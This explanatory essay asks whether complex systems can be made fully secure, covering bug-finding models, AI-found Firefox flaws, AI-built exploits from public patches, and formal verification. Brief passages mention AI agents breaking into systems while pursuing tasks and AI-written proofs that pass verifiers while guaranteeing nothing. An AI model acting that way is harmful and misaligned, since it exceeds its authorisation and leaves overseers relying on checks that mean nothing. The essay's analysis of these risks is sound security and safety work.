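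A claim that nobody can refute by observation may still be true. "Everyone now alive will die" also has no time limit, and people rightly believe it because they know a good deal about how bodies age, death rates rise steeply in old age, and a version with a deadline, such as "nobody now alive will reach 200", can be tested. Herley and van Oorschot also caution against treating refutability as the final test of a theory. The philosopher Karl Popper, who proposed that test, once said that Darwinism failed it but later retracted this.

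Yampolskiy's thesis could be tested in a similar way if it specified a hazard and a deadline. For example, someone could predict that attackers will break into at least half of all internet-facing file servers of a certain type within ten years, and then count how many were breached. The owner of a particular server can learn very little from the thesis as it stands. If anything, Herley's argument supports the conclusion that nobody can prove a system secure against everything, because it explains why a long run without incidents can't replace the missing proof.

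Herley's argument also applies to the design measures people recommend once they accept that some defences will fail. No observation could refute the claim that an office is insecure if it gives its mail agent too much access. It is better to claim that an attacker who controls the agent cannot open the contracts folder, which a tester can check by taking control of the agent and trying.

### Making an attack cost more than it yields

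If perfect security is out of reach, defenders can still pursue the familiar goal that Bullwinkel and colleagues propose, which is to make an attack cost more than it yields, ideally by a wide margin. Security then becomes a matter of degree. Repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 language models, raise the cost of an attack by removing the easy methods. Laws can also raise it by punishing attackers and requiring companies to meet security standards. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that jailbreaking most models was still cheap, so by their own standard, those models' built-in restrictions gave little protection to anything valuable.

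Defenders can try to measure the cost of breaking into a system by offering a reward, called a bug bounty, to anyone who reports a way in. If a company offers $100,000 and nobody claims it, Böhme considers the system at least as secure as that sum suggests. This assumes that capable people know about the offer and have no better one. Two brokers who trade in attack methods were paying $2.5 million to $3 million for one that takes full and lasting control of a phone, and a third later advertised $20 million. A security director at Google took the higher offer as a sign that phones had become harder to break into, though it could also mean that demand had grown.

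Comparing an attacker's cost with the gain from a single victim can mislead a defender when attackers reuse their work. Suppose a method of breaking into phones costs $3 million. A thief who can use it on 10,000 phones before the manufacturer repairs the flaw pays $300 a phone, so an owner may be worth attacking even if their messages are worth far less than $3 million. The incentive to attack depends on the total gain from everyone who uses the same software, which an individual owner can neither estimate nor do much to change.

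The comparison doesn't hold for attackers who don't care about profit, but even they have budgets. A defence that costs $5,000 to break will stop a sacked employee who is willing to lose $2,000 for revenge, but not a government prepared to spend $20 million. AI agents that break into systems while pursuing a task fit the comparison even less well, because they spend their operator's money and gain nothing themselves.

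A defender needs to know what the target is worth to a profit-seeking thief, or how much a government can afford to spend on attacking it. Few organisations can make an attack too expensive for a determined state, though they can still limit what it gets for its money.

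## Whether defenders can find every flaw first

Defenders can make attacks harder by finding and repairing flaws before attackers use them. The case for planning around failure relies on the premise that no method finds every flaw, so it would be much weaker for a program in which defenders could find and repair them all. Security engineers long considered this out of reach. In 2026, AI models began finding hundreds of flaws in well-tested software, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced that defenders could now expect to find every flaw.

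### Anderson's counting model

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) contains a calculation suggesting that attackers will find flaws before defenders do. Anderson imagined a large product, such as Windows 2000, with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers in Belfast. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of researchers and the help of allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

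With a million bugs in the product, a tester comes across one about every 1,000 hours. In a year, Paddy therefore finds about one bug and Brian finds about 10,000. But Paddy needs only one that Brian has missed. If a bug turns up on average once in *M* hours, the chance that it stays hidden through *t* hours of testing is e<sup>−t/M</sup>. The chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is therefore

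1 − e<sup>−10,000,000/1,000,000,000</sup> = 1 − e<sup>−0.01</sup> ≈ 1%.

Brian has done 10,000 times as much work, and Paddy still has a 99% chance of holding a bug that Brian doesn't know about.

Anderson's paper gives different results: Brian finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. Those figures would require 100 million hours of testing a year, ten times what the paper gives him. The error overstates the defender's chances, so correcting it strengthens Anderson's point. After ten years at the stated rates, Brian would have less than a 10% chance of having found Paddy's original bug, and Paddy would have found about nine more.

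Anderson concluded that even an attacker with very moderate resources can break anything large and complex, but he considered three reasons this might not hold. One is that perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy would then need 100,000 hours to find a useful one. He could recruit 100 volunteers or, more realistically, trade bugs with other groups. This slows Paddy down, but Brian's chance of knowing about any particular bug is still 1%.

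A single repair may also remove many bugs at once. If half of the critical bugs are stack overflows, a type of memory error, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) might eliminate all of them. Mathematical proof can also rule out whole classes of flaw. In Anderson's model, however, removing half the bugs only doubles the time Paddy needs to find one, so these methods have to remove nearly all the bugs to make a large difference.

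The third option is to make the trusted computing base small enough for testers to find its bugs. If it had 100 bugs instead of a million, and each was as hard to find as before, Paddy would need 10 million hours to find one, or 10,000 years at his pace. Anderson doubted this approach for commercial reasons, because a minimal trusted computing base makes applications harder to write, and operating system vendors compete to attract application developers.

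### A defender with far more time

The model gives a very different result if Brian has 10 billion hours of testing a year, roughly what 1.1 million computers could do running nonstop. Each bug then has an e<sup>−10</sup> chance of staying hidden, so about 45 of the original million remain. Paddy would need an average of 22 million hours to find one of those, which would take him 22,000 years at 1,000 hours a year. Anderson's conclusion therefore depends on how much testing the defender can afford, and AI makes large amounts of testing easier to buy than it was in 2001.

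This reversal depends on the model's simplifying assumption that all bugs are equally hard to find. In real software, some bugs appear on the first day and others need a rare combination of events. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, worked out what happens when difficulty varies. They wanted to explain a pattern that a researcher named Adams had found in the records of IBM's mainframe operating systems. The failure rate fell only in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the amount of testing so far, so ten times as much testing made failures only ten times rarer. This was puzzling because each bug's chance of surviving falls exponentially with testing, and one might expect the failure rate of the whole system to fall exponentially too.

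Their explanation is that testing removes the easy bugs first and leaves the hard ones. If bug *i* makes a fraction *E*<sub>i</sub> of tests fail, the failure rate after *t* tests is

*E*(*t*) = Σ *E*<sub>i</sub> e<sup>−E<sub>i</sub>t</sup> ≈ *k*/*t*,

where *k* is a constant smaller than the original number of bugs. Each term in the sum falls exponentially, but the terms fall at very different speeds. By the time one group of bugs has almost gone, a harder group causes most of the remaining failures. The approximation works for large systems over a wide range of testing times, provided that the bugs' failure rates are spread over many orders of magnitude.

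Suppose the million bugs fall into ten equal groups. Each bug in the easiest group turns up on average once in 1,000 hours, each in the next group once in 10,000 hours, and so on up to once in a trillion hours. The table compares this mixture with Anderson's bugs, which are all equally hard to find.

| Brian's testing (hours) | Equally hard: bugs left | Equally hard: hours for Paddy to find one | Mixed: bugs left | Mixed: hours for Paddy to find one |
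|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 990,000 | 1,010 | 526,000 | 213 |
| 1 billion | 368,000 | 2,700 | 326,000 | 21,300 |
| 10 billion | 45 | 22 million | 226,000 | 213,000 |
| 100 billion | 0 | none to find | 127,000 | 2.2 million |

With mixed bugs, Brian never gets close to finding them all. Each tenfold increase in his testing removes only about another 100,000, but it still protects the system by making Paddy's search ten times as long. After Brian has tested for 10 billion hours, 226,000 bugs remain, yet Paddy would need 213 years to find one on his own. A system can therefore have many undiscovered flaws and still face a low risk of attack.

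The result also implies that, in this example, Brian has to spend about 47,000 hours to add one hour to Paddy's search. That ratio is the constant *k*, which can't exceed the number of bugs at the start, so its upper limit is much lower for a small program than for a large one. An attacker with a large budget can still win when some bugs are harder to find than others, but if all the bugs were equally hard to find, a defender with enough money could shut everyone out.

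These figures assume that Brian and Paddy test in the same way. Brady and colleagues noted that a testing team usually makes quick progress and then reaches diminishing returns. But another tester who takes over the program often finds important bugs quickly, because the first team tested only the kinds of use that occurred to it. An attacker is also a new tester, and may find a bug much sooner than the table suggests.

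Real programs do sometimes run low on flaws that people can find. In a 2006 study, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that people reported new vulnerabilities in the core of OpenBSD, a free operating system, at a falling rate over six years (cited in *Economics*, a chapter of Anderson's 2020 textbook *Security Engineering*). However, both halves of the table predict a falling rate, so it doesn't show whether the supply of flaws will run out.

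### Mozilla's claim that defects are finite

In April 2026 Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argued in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* that software can run out of zero-days, which are flaws its makers don't yet know about. Holley wrote that companies like Mozilla had previously quietly accepted that they couldn't eliminate every exploit. They tried instead to make exploits too expensive for all but attackers with almost unlimited budgets.

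Mozilla had relied heavily on fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing reaches some parts of the code much better than others. The best human researchers find what it misses by reasoning through the source code, but few people can do this and it takes a long time. That favoured attackers, who could spend months of expert work finding a single flaw, while Mozilla had to protect the whole browser.

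Holley argued that AI removes this advantage by making expert code review cheap. Mozilla had found no category of flaw that people could find but Claude Mythos Preview could not. An elite researcher could also have found every flaw the model did, and Holley doubted that future models would discover entirely new kinds beyond human understanding. Developers build Firefox in modules so that people can reason about it, which limits how complicated its flaws can be. Holley concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders would finally be able to find them all.

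Anderson's model also has a finite number of defects, exactly a million. Holley's point about how hard flaws are to find is more important. If an AI model finds the most obscure flaws almost as easily as the common ones, Firefox's bugs will behave less like the mixed bugs in the table and more like the ones that are equally hard to find, and enough searching could remove them all.

Some of the flaws Mozilla has published support this. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes one that had been in the browser for 20 years. Another appeared only when a web page contained a table with more than 65,535 rows and an unusual setting. Fuzzers had missed it for years because random inputs would almost never have that form. But someone reading the code can see that it stores a row count in 16 bits, which can't hold a number above 65,535, and can then build a table that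 exceeds that limit.

The close match between what people and the model can find is weaker evidence than it looks. A flaw that neither can find would be missing from both lists, so the lists could agree perfectly and still be incomplete. Holley also qualified the claim in a footnote, noting that as AI writes more code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and their bugs may grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Holley called human comprehensibility essential in critical software such as browsers and operating systems.

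New code can also introduce flaws, even if people can understand it. Mozilla planned to have AI check each change as developers submit it. If developers introduced 20 flaws a month and the checks caught 95% of them, one would still get through each month, so the number of undiscovered flaws could stay very low but wouldn't stay at zero.

### What the Firefox counts show

Firefox's figures provide a partial test of Holley's claim. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week search in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went through nearly 6,000 source files and found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equivalent to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025. Firefox 148 included most of the fixes.

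Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 more flaws, all found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of these high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. In November, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reported that a new OpenAI model had helped find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the browser. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model also showed that 30 known flaws were more serious than people had thought.

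The totals of 22, 271 and 81 are not directly comparable, because the first two include less severe flaws and the 81 are all high-severity. Counting only high-severity flaws gives 14, 180 and 81. These counts still come from different models searching different versions of the browser with different amounts of effort, so the fall after April may mean that flaws were becoming scarce or only that the later search was smaller.

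The 81 flaws may include old ones that the April search missed, new ones in code written since, or both. Either way, Firefox still had dozens of serious unknown flaws after the largest clean-up in its history. Soon after the April release, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found every flaw. A few versions later, it fixed two critical flaws for which someone had already published exploit code, as SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerabilities Patched With Fresh Chrome 150, Firefox 152 Updates* reported. Mozilla knew of no attacks that used them.

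Estimating how many flaws remain would take a different kind of test. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Two teams could do the same with flaws by independently searching one version of a program. If they found *a* and *b* flaws, with *c* in common, the estimated total would be *a* × *b* / *c*. Searches that found 180 and 81 flaws would suggest a total of 243 if they had 60 in common, or 4,860 if they had only three. The real Firefox searches can't provide such an estimate, because Mozilla repaired the flaws from one search before the next. The method also underestimates the total if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws.

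People who lack such estimates often count CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. For Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 flaws it had found internally, including those found with Mythos Preview, under just three CVEs. It now publishes a separate advisory for each flaw, so the same work would produce 316 entries. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone don't reliably measure security, because companies don't have to register the flaws they find themselves. A sudden rise in CVEs may mean that a program has become more dangerous, its makers are searching harder, or they have changed how they count flaws.

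The number of flaws also differs from the number of ways to break in. Mozilla usually rates a flaw as high severity by the type of crash it causes, without checking whether anyone could exploit it. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with very limited access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker generally needs one flaw to take over that process and another to escape it. When Ben Asher and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn the flaws it had found into attacks, it succeeded with only two, after several hundred attempts costing about $4,000. Both attacks worked only in a test environment without the sandbox.

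Exploiting flaws has since become much easier. GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 known Linux vulnerabilities it reproduced, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same research tools. Defenders can no longer assume a flaw is harmless just because turning it into an attack would take too much skilled work.

Mozilla also learned from attacks that failed. Outside researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their properties. Mozilla changed the browser to lock these templates by default rather than repairing each case separately. When its engineers read the records of the AI searches, they saw many attempts to escape this way, and the change had blocked them all. The change put Anderson's second way out into practice and protected Firefox against flaws of this type that nobody had found.

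### From finding to fixing

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. In 2001, Anderson joked that Brian would send so many bug reports that Microsoft would start discarding them unread. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a similar problem among people who maintain open-source software, many of whom now have to handle more reports in the same limited time. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's clean-up, far more than most open-source projects could call on. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), Linux developers received 304 critical findings, with suggested repairs, from OpenAI's work with GPT-6 Cyber.

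A repair can also help attackers. When developers change public source code to fix a flaw, anyone can compare the old and new versions and work out what was wrong. Users' copies still contain the flaw until they install the update, a period engineers call the patch gap. Attackers have exploited it for decades, but doing so used to take considerable skill and speed.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tested how much of that work AI can now do. They gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, and up to 48 hours to build an attack. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read a file on their computer.

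Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the whole project. They spent about as much on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser. Those all failed, though the researchers cautioned that better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

Keeping source code secret offers only limited protection. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code isn't public. Each attack gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

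In Anderson's model, Paddy would need an average of a billion hours to find one particular bug. Once Brian publishes a repair for it, Paddy may be able to exploit it within two days on any machine that hasn't been updated. As Anderson recounts in *Economics*, Eric Rescorla argued in the early 2000s that removing one flaw makes little difference to an attacker's chance of finding another, so frequent disclosure and patching wastes money unless attackers are likely to find the same flaws. Ashish Arora and others replied with data showing that public disclosure made companies repair flaws faster. Attacks rose at first, but the number of reported vulnerabilities fell over time.

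AI strengthens Rescorla's argument by making it riskier to publish a repair, but weakens it by making attackers more likely to find the same flaws on their own, since they can run similar models on the same code. Open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* If the shorter lag also applies to finding flaws in browsers, attackers with open models could find by November many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found in April, so leaving those flaws unrepaired would have been unwise.

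Mozilla has tried to shorten the patch gap and to reveal less during it. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla has halved the time between Firefox releases to a week. It also now withholds the tests that accompany a fix until users can get the update, because attackers can learn from those tests how the flaw works. Mozilla plans to publish fixes for different layers of defence at different times, so that an attacker who learned from one fix how to take over the process that displays a page would still have to find a way out of the sandbox without the help of another fix.

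That plan would probably not have stopped the attacks on the most recent versions in the Epoch AI experiment, because those attacks combined a flaw taken from a published repair with an unpublished one. The researchers reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and they expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. They also warned that weekly updates may be too slow, since GLM 5.3 needed less than two days.

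Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that AI favours defenders, provided they can repair flaws and get the repairs to users quickly. Firefox is a relatively easy case, because one organisation controls the code and can send updates directly to users every week. Anderson points out that Linux also runs inside televisions, air conditioners and cars, and that its developers can't update those products themselves. If the manufacturer of an air conditioner never passes on a repair, the flaw stays in the machine, and attackers can use the published repair to find it.

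## What mathematical proof can and cannot guarantee

Searching a program for flaws cannot show that none remain, however long the search lasts. A mathematical proof might, because it can cover every possible input, including those nobody has thought to try. Theorems of computer science limit such proofs but do not rule them out altogether, though people who believe that full security is impossible often say they do.

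### What the undecidability results rule out

A decision procedure for a question is a program that always finishes and gives the right answer in every case. A question is undecidable if no such procedure can exist. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that it is undecidable whether a program has a given behaviour, if some programs have that behaviour and others lack it. For example, no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever send a password over a network, although it is easy to check whether the program's text contains the word "password".

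Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, proved a result of this kind with a short argument. Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose someone has built a perfect detector, D, that correctly labels every program as a virus or as harmless. An attacker can then defeat it as follows:

1. The attacker writes a program, C, that includes a copy of D.
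2. When C runs, it first applies D to C's own code.
3. If D labels C a virus, C stops without infecting anything. C is therefore not a virus, and D was wrong.
4. If D labels C harmless, C infects another program. C is therefore a virus, and D was wrong again.

D gets C wrong either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no general procedure can determine whether an access right could leak. Before Alice lets Bob read a file, for example, she may want to know whether any sequence of permitted commands could pass that right to a stranger. In the paper's model, a table records each user's rights over each file, and commands change the table. Such a table can imitate any computer. A chain of entries stands for the computer's memory, each command carries out one step, and a right leaks exactly when the computation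 reaches a chosen final state. A procedure that could predict every leak could therefore predict whether any given computation will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Real machines have limited memory, so the question is decidable in principle, but the calculation can still take impractically long.

None of this prevents someone from proving that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits" of people verifying operating systems, who would have to work on restricted or individual cases. They gave a procedure for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they admitted such systems were too simple to be realistic. Cohen likewise pointed out that a suitable detector can catch any particular virus, although an attacker can alter a virus to evade a given detector.

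No checker can handle every program, always reach an answer and never be wrong, but a checker can do any two. Security engineers usually give up on always reaching an answer. Their checker accepts the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones. Suppose a program looks up a row in a 100-row table, and the row number comes from a long calculation. The number may never exceed 100, but the checker cannot prove that, so it rejects the program. The programmer then adds a line that stops the program if the number is too large, which makes the proof easy. Developers choose which programs to write, so they never need to write one like C.

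Rejecting every program that lacks a proof is harder for someone who has to run other people's programs. Cohen warned that such cautious rules block legitimate sharing, and that systems using them tend over time to isolate every user. The theorems support the premise that no method rules out every flaw, as long as "method" means one procedure for all programs. They leave open whether the developers of a particular file server could prove that it never gives Alice's files to Bob.

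### How the developers of seL4 proved a kernel correct

Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification of what it may do. People write the specification and a mathematical model of how the computer carries out instructions, then write a proof that every possible run of the program in that model meets the specification. A separate program, called a proof checker, checks each step of the proof.

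The FreeBSD flaw shows how this works on a small scale. Suppose the faulty routine has room for *N* bytes and receives *n* bytes to copy. The specification is that it never writes outside that space. Copying fills positions 0 to *n* − 1, so the proof must show that *n* ≤ *N*. In the original code, *n* could be as large as 400, more than *N*, so the proof fails at this step, and this locates the flaw. The repaired code copies the bytes only if *n* ≤ *N*, so the proof holds for every possible message.

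The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, or an operating system kernel that keeps programs apart and leaves most other jobs, such as storing files, to outside software. The paper *seL4* reports a proof that the kernel's C code does what an abstract specification allows. The project later added proofs of integrity (nobody can change data without permission) and confidentiality (nobody can read data without permission). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

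The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the boot code and the assembly code (written in a notation close to the processor's own instructions) were all correct. The boot code alone was about 1,200 lines, according to Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group that developed seL4. The developers have since removed some of these assumptions. On certain processors, an automatic tool proves that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so the result no longer depends on the compiler being correct. But seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that faults may remain in the boot code, the assembly code and the code that manages the processor's caches, which people have reviewed by hand.

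The confidentiality proof also excludes timing channels, in which one program learns a secret by measuring how long something takes. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, the developers are working on a proof that covers timing channels and on a version for processors with several cores. Some configurations have fewer proofs than others, so the seL4 project publishes a list of which properties hold on which platforms. A company that buys a device "running seL4" would need to check that list to know which proofs apply to it.

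### What cheaper proofs change

For decades, the main reason developers didn't verify ordinary software was the amount of work it took. At the rate of the seL4 project, one person verifies about 435 lines a year. A program of ten million lines would take 23,000 person-years, even if the effort grew only in proportion to its length. The developers would also have to revise the proof after every change to the code.

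Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the start-up Theorem. The libraries already had small test programs for fuzzing, which tests code on random inputs, and each program covered one part of a library. Claude proved that each test program would exit normally on every input below a certain size, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

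According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points and all inputs under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, and that Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs along the way that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

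The guarantee covers only the parts of each library that the tests reach, running as a single thread on a model of Linux and RISC-V, a family of processors. Most servers use x86 processors, which run different machine code, so the proofs don't carry over to them directly. A week later, Leip (2026) presented a similar proof for an x86 program in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. The proven property is also narrow, since a library that checks digital signatures could accept a forged one without ever crashing.

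In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved much more about a single system. With AI agents writing the proofs, they verified xv6, a small operating system kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. If both of them worked on it throughout, that is a little over half a person-year. Their proof covers the compiled kernel, including the boot code and assembly code that the original seL4 proof assumed correct. The kernel came from an existing system not designed for verification, and the work exposed 11 bugs in it. One of their theorems is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can display only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors.

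A system that displays nothing would satisfy that theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that xv6 never does certain wrong things, but they haven't proved that it keeps working, or that one program cannot learn another's secrets. They note that anyone can run the system and see that it responds, but some input might still make it freeze. If a policy requires the payroll program to run on the last Friday of the month, a frozen system is a security failure.

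Making proofs easier to produce weakens two premises of the argument that no complex system can be fully secured. The first is that defenders must find bugs one by one, as Brian does in Anderson's example. A proof that a program has no memory errors rules out all of them at once in the code it covers, which would block the large share of real attacks that exploit such errors. The second premise is that systems keep changing. This matters less if AI can update the proof whenever a developer changes the code and the company releases only versions that pass.

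Proof checking doesn't require anyone to trust the AI that writes the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again. But a valid proof doesn't show that people asked for the right thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing specifications and models. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the record of verified software supports their conclusion.

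### How attackers can still break a verified system

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote and verified a file-compression program called lean-zip. They proved that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. But a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. The theorem also applies only to files that lean-zip itself compressed, while an attacker would construct a malicious file by hand. The agents proved other theorems too, but each covers only what someone thought to write down. Nobody at Google thought to require that a cropped picture contain no trace of the part the user removed, so a proof of the Markup tool would probably not have revealed its flaw.

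A specification can also be empty. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes how a verifier can accept AI-written code whose proof is unrelated to any meaningful requirement. It proposes an automatic test that the code guarantees something defined in the specification, but a condition that is true of every number would pass. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people used to trust projects such as seL4 partly because years of expert work and peer review made trivial theorems unlikely. AI has removed that safeguard by making it easy to prove trivial theorems in bulk. Keles wants people to name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

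Flaws also survive in the code around the verified part. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. The study found 16 bugs, mostly where verified code met the ordinary code connecting it to the network and the disk, and none in the verified protocols.

The same thing happened with lean-zip, a program verified in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a programmer asked Claude to attack the program without telling it that the program had been verified. After 105 million test runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the program's own code. But it could crash the program with a 156-byte archive falsely labeled as containing several exabytes of data, because nobody had verified the part that reads archives.

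Claude also found a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language in which the agents had written both the program and its proofs. The runtime is supporting code that every Lean program needs. To store *n* bytes, it reserves 24 + *n* bytes of memory. If *n* is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the largest number the machine can hold, the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and then tries to read a vast amount of data into them. A proof about lean-zip could not have revealed this error, because the runtime was part of lean-zip's trusted computing base, the code that the proofs assume is correct.

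Hardware can undermine a proof even when the software has no errors. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of attacks that exploit how processors save time by predicting what a program will do next. When a processor reaches a length check, it may predict that the check will succeed and start running the instructions that follow. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, and an attacker can read them by timing later operations. In one version of the attack, the processor runs past the same kind of check that fixed the FreeBSD flaw. In the usual mathematical model of a processor, instructions after a failed check never run, so a proof based on that model remains valid even as secret data leaks. Models can also contain mistakes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found one in the official RISC-V model, which they had used to define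 how the processor behaves.

Attackers can also target the tools that build a program. Ken Thompson described the classic attack in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. As Cohen summarises it, an altered C compiler recognises the login program and adds a backdoor for the attacker. It also recognises new versions of the compiler and adds the same behaviour to them. Someone could then read or verify the source code of both programs and find nothing wrong. Proving properties of the compiled program defeats this attack, which is one reason Anthropic and the xv6 project worked on machine code. They still rely on the proof checker and the tools that produced it.

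Proofs in cryptography rest on a different type of assumption. A typical theorem is that anyone who can break an encryption method can also solve a certain mathematical problem. Cryptographers assume the problem is hard because many people have tried and failed to solve it efficiently, but nobody has proved that it is. Lattice cryptography, for example, which is designed to resist quantum computers, depends on problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

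In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen published *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, a preprint with a quantum algorithm that appeared to solve some lattice problems in polynomial time. The work needed to solve them would then grow far more slowly with problem size than the exponential rate cryptographers hope for. About a week later, two researchers independently found a mistake in one step. Chen could not repair it and withdrew the claim. In August 2024 NIST adopted two lattice methods, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, as standards. The failure of one attack does not show that lattice problems are hard or that a later attack will fail.

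If a lattice problem turns out to be easier than cryptographers thought, the theorems that link encryption methods to it remain true but guarantee less security. Software that uses ML-KEM therefore needs a way to replace it, even if someone has proved that the software implements it correctly.

### Proposals for AI with proved guarantees

Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that the chance of an unacceptable effect is below one in a million.

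For some uses, an engineer could write such a specification now. An AI that controls a chemical tank might have to keep the pressure below a fixed limit, and physics provides a reasonable model of how valves and heaters affect pressure. A specification for Alice's mail agent is harder to write. The rule "Never send a file from the contracts folder to an outside address" is precise enough for a proof, but the agent could obey it and still write a reply that admits legal liability, or repeat a confidential price in its own words. Critics object that nobody can list every harm an agent might cause in the open world, or define "harm" precisely enough for a proof. Keles similarly argues that in ordinary software, engineers can define correct behaviour for a database but struggle to do so for the parts that people use directly.

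Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a specification need not capture everything people value. They describe specifications ranging from narrow rules for a single application to a full account of human wishes, and argue that guarantees short of the full account would still be useful. World models can include uncertainty about how things work, and AI can help write models and specifications for people to inspect. Verification doesn't require understanding the inside of a neural network, because the verifier can check each plan the AI proposes and block any that lacks a proof.

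This reply is convincing where people can name the unacceptable outcomes and a few physical quantities determine them, but weaker where the rule depends on what something means. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls the proposals speculative. It recommends guarding an AI with simpler, well-understood systems, but notes that some guards need AI themselves. A rule that a self-driving car must never hit a pedestrian is easy to write, but the car needs machine learning to recognise a pedestrian. A proof about the car's steering would depend on a component whose reliability people can estimate only by testing.

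*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman et al., 2025) argues that formal methods are essential wherever failure could be catastrophic, including in superintelligent AI. This argument establishes a need for guarantees but does not show that anyone can supply them. The paper's example of higher standards is a 400,000-line NASA program on which the agency spends about $30 million a year. The program has about 0.01 bugs per 1,000 lines, compared with 15 to 50 in typical professional software, or roughly four bugs in total instead of at least 6,000. However, its purpose is far easier to specify than that of a general-purpose AI.

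## Whether a language model can resist every malicious input

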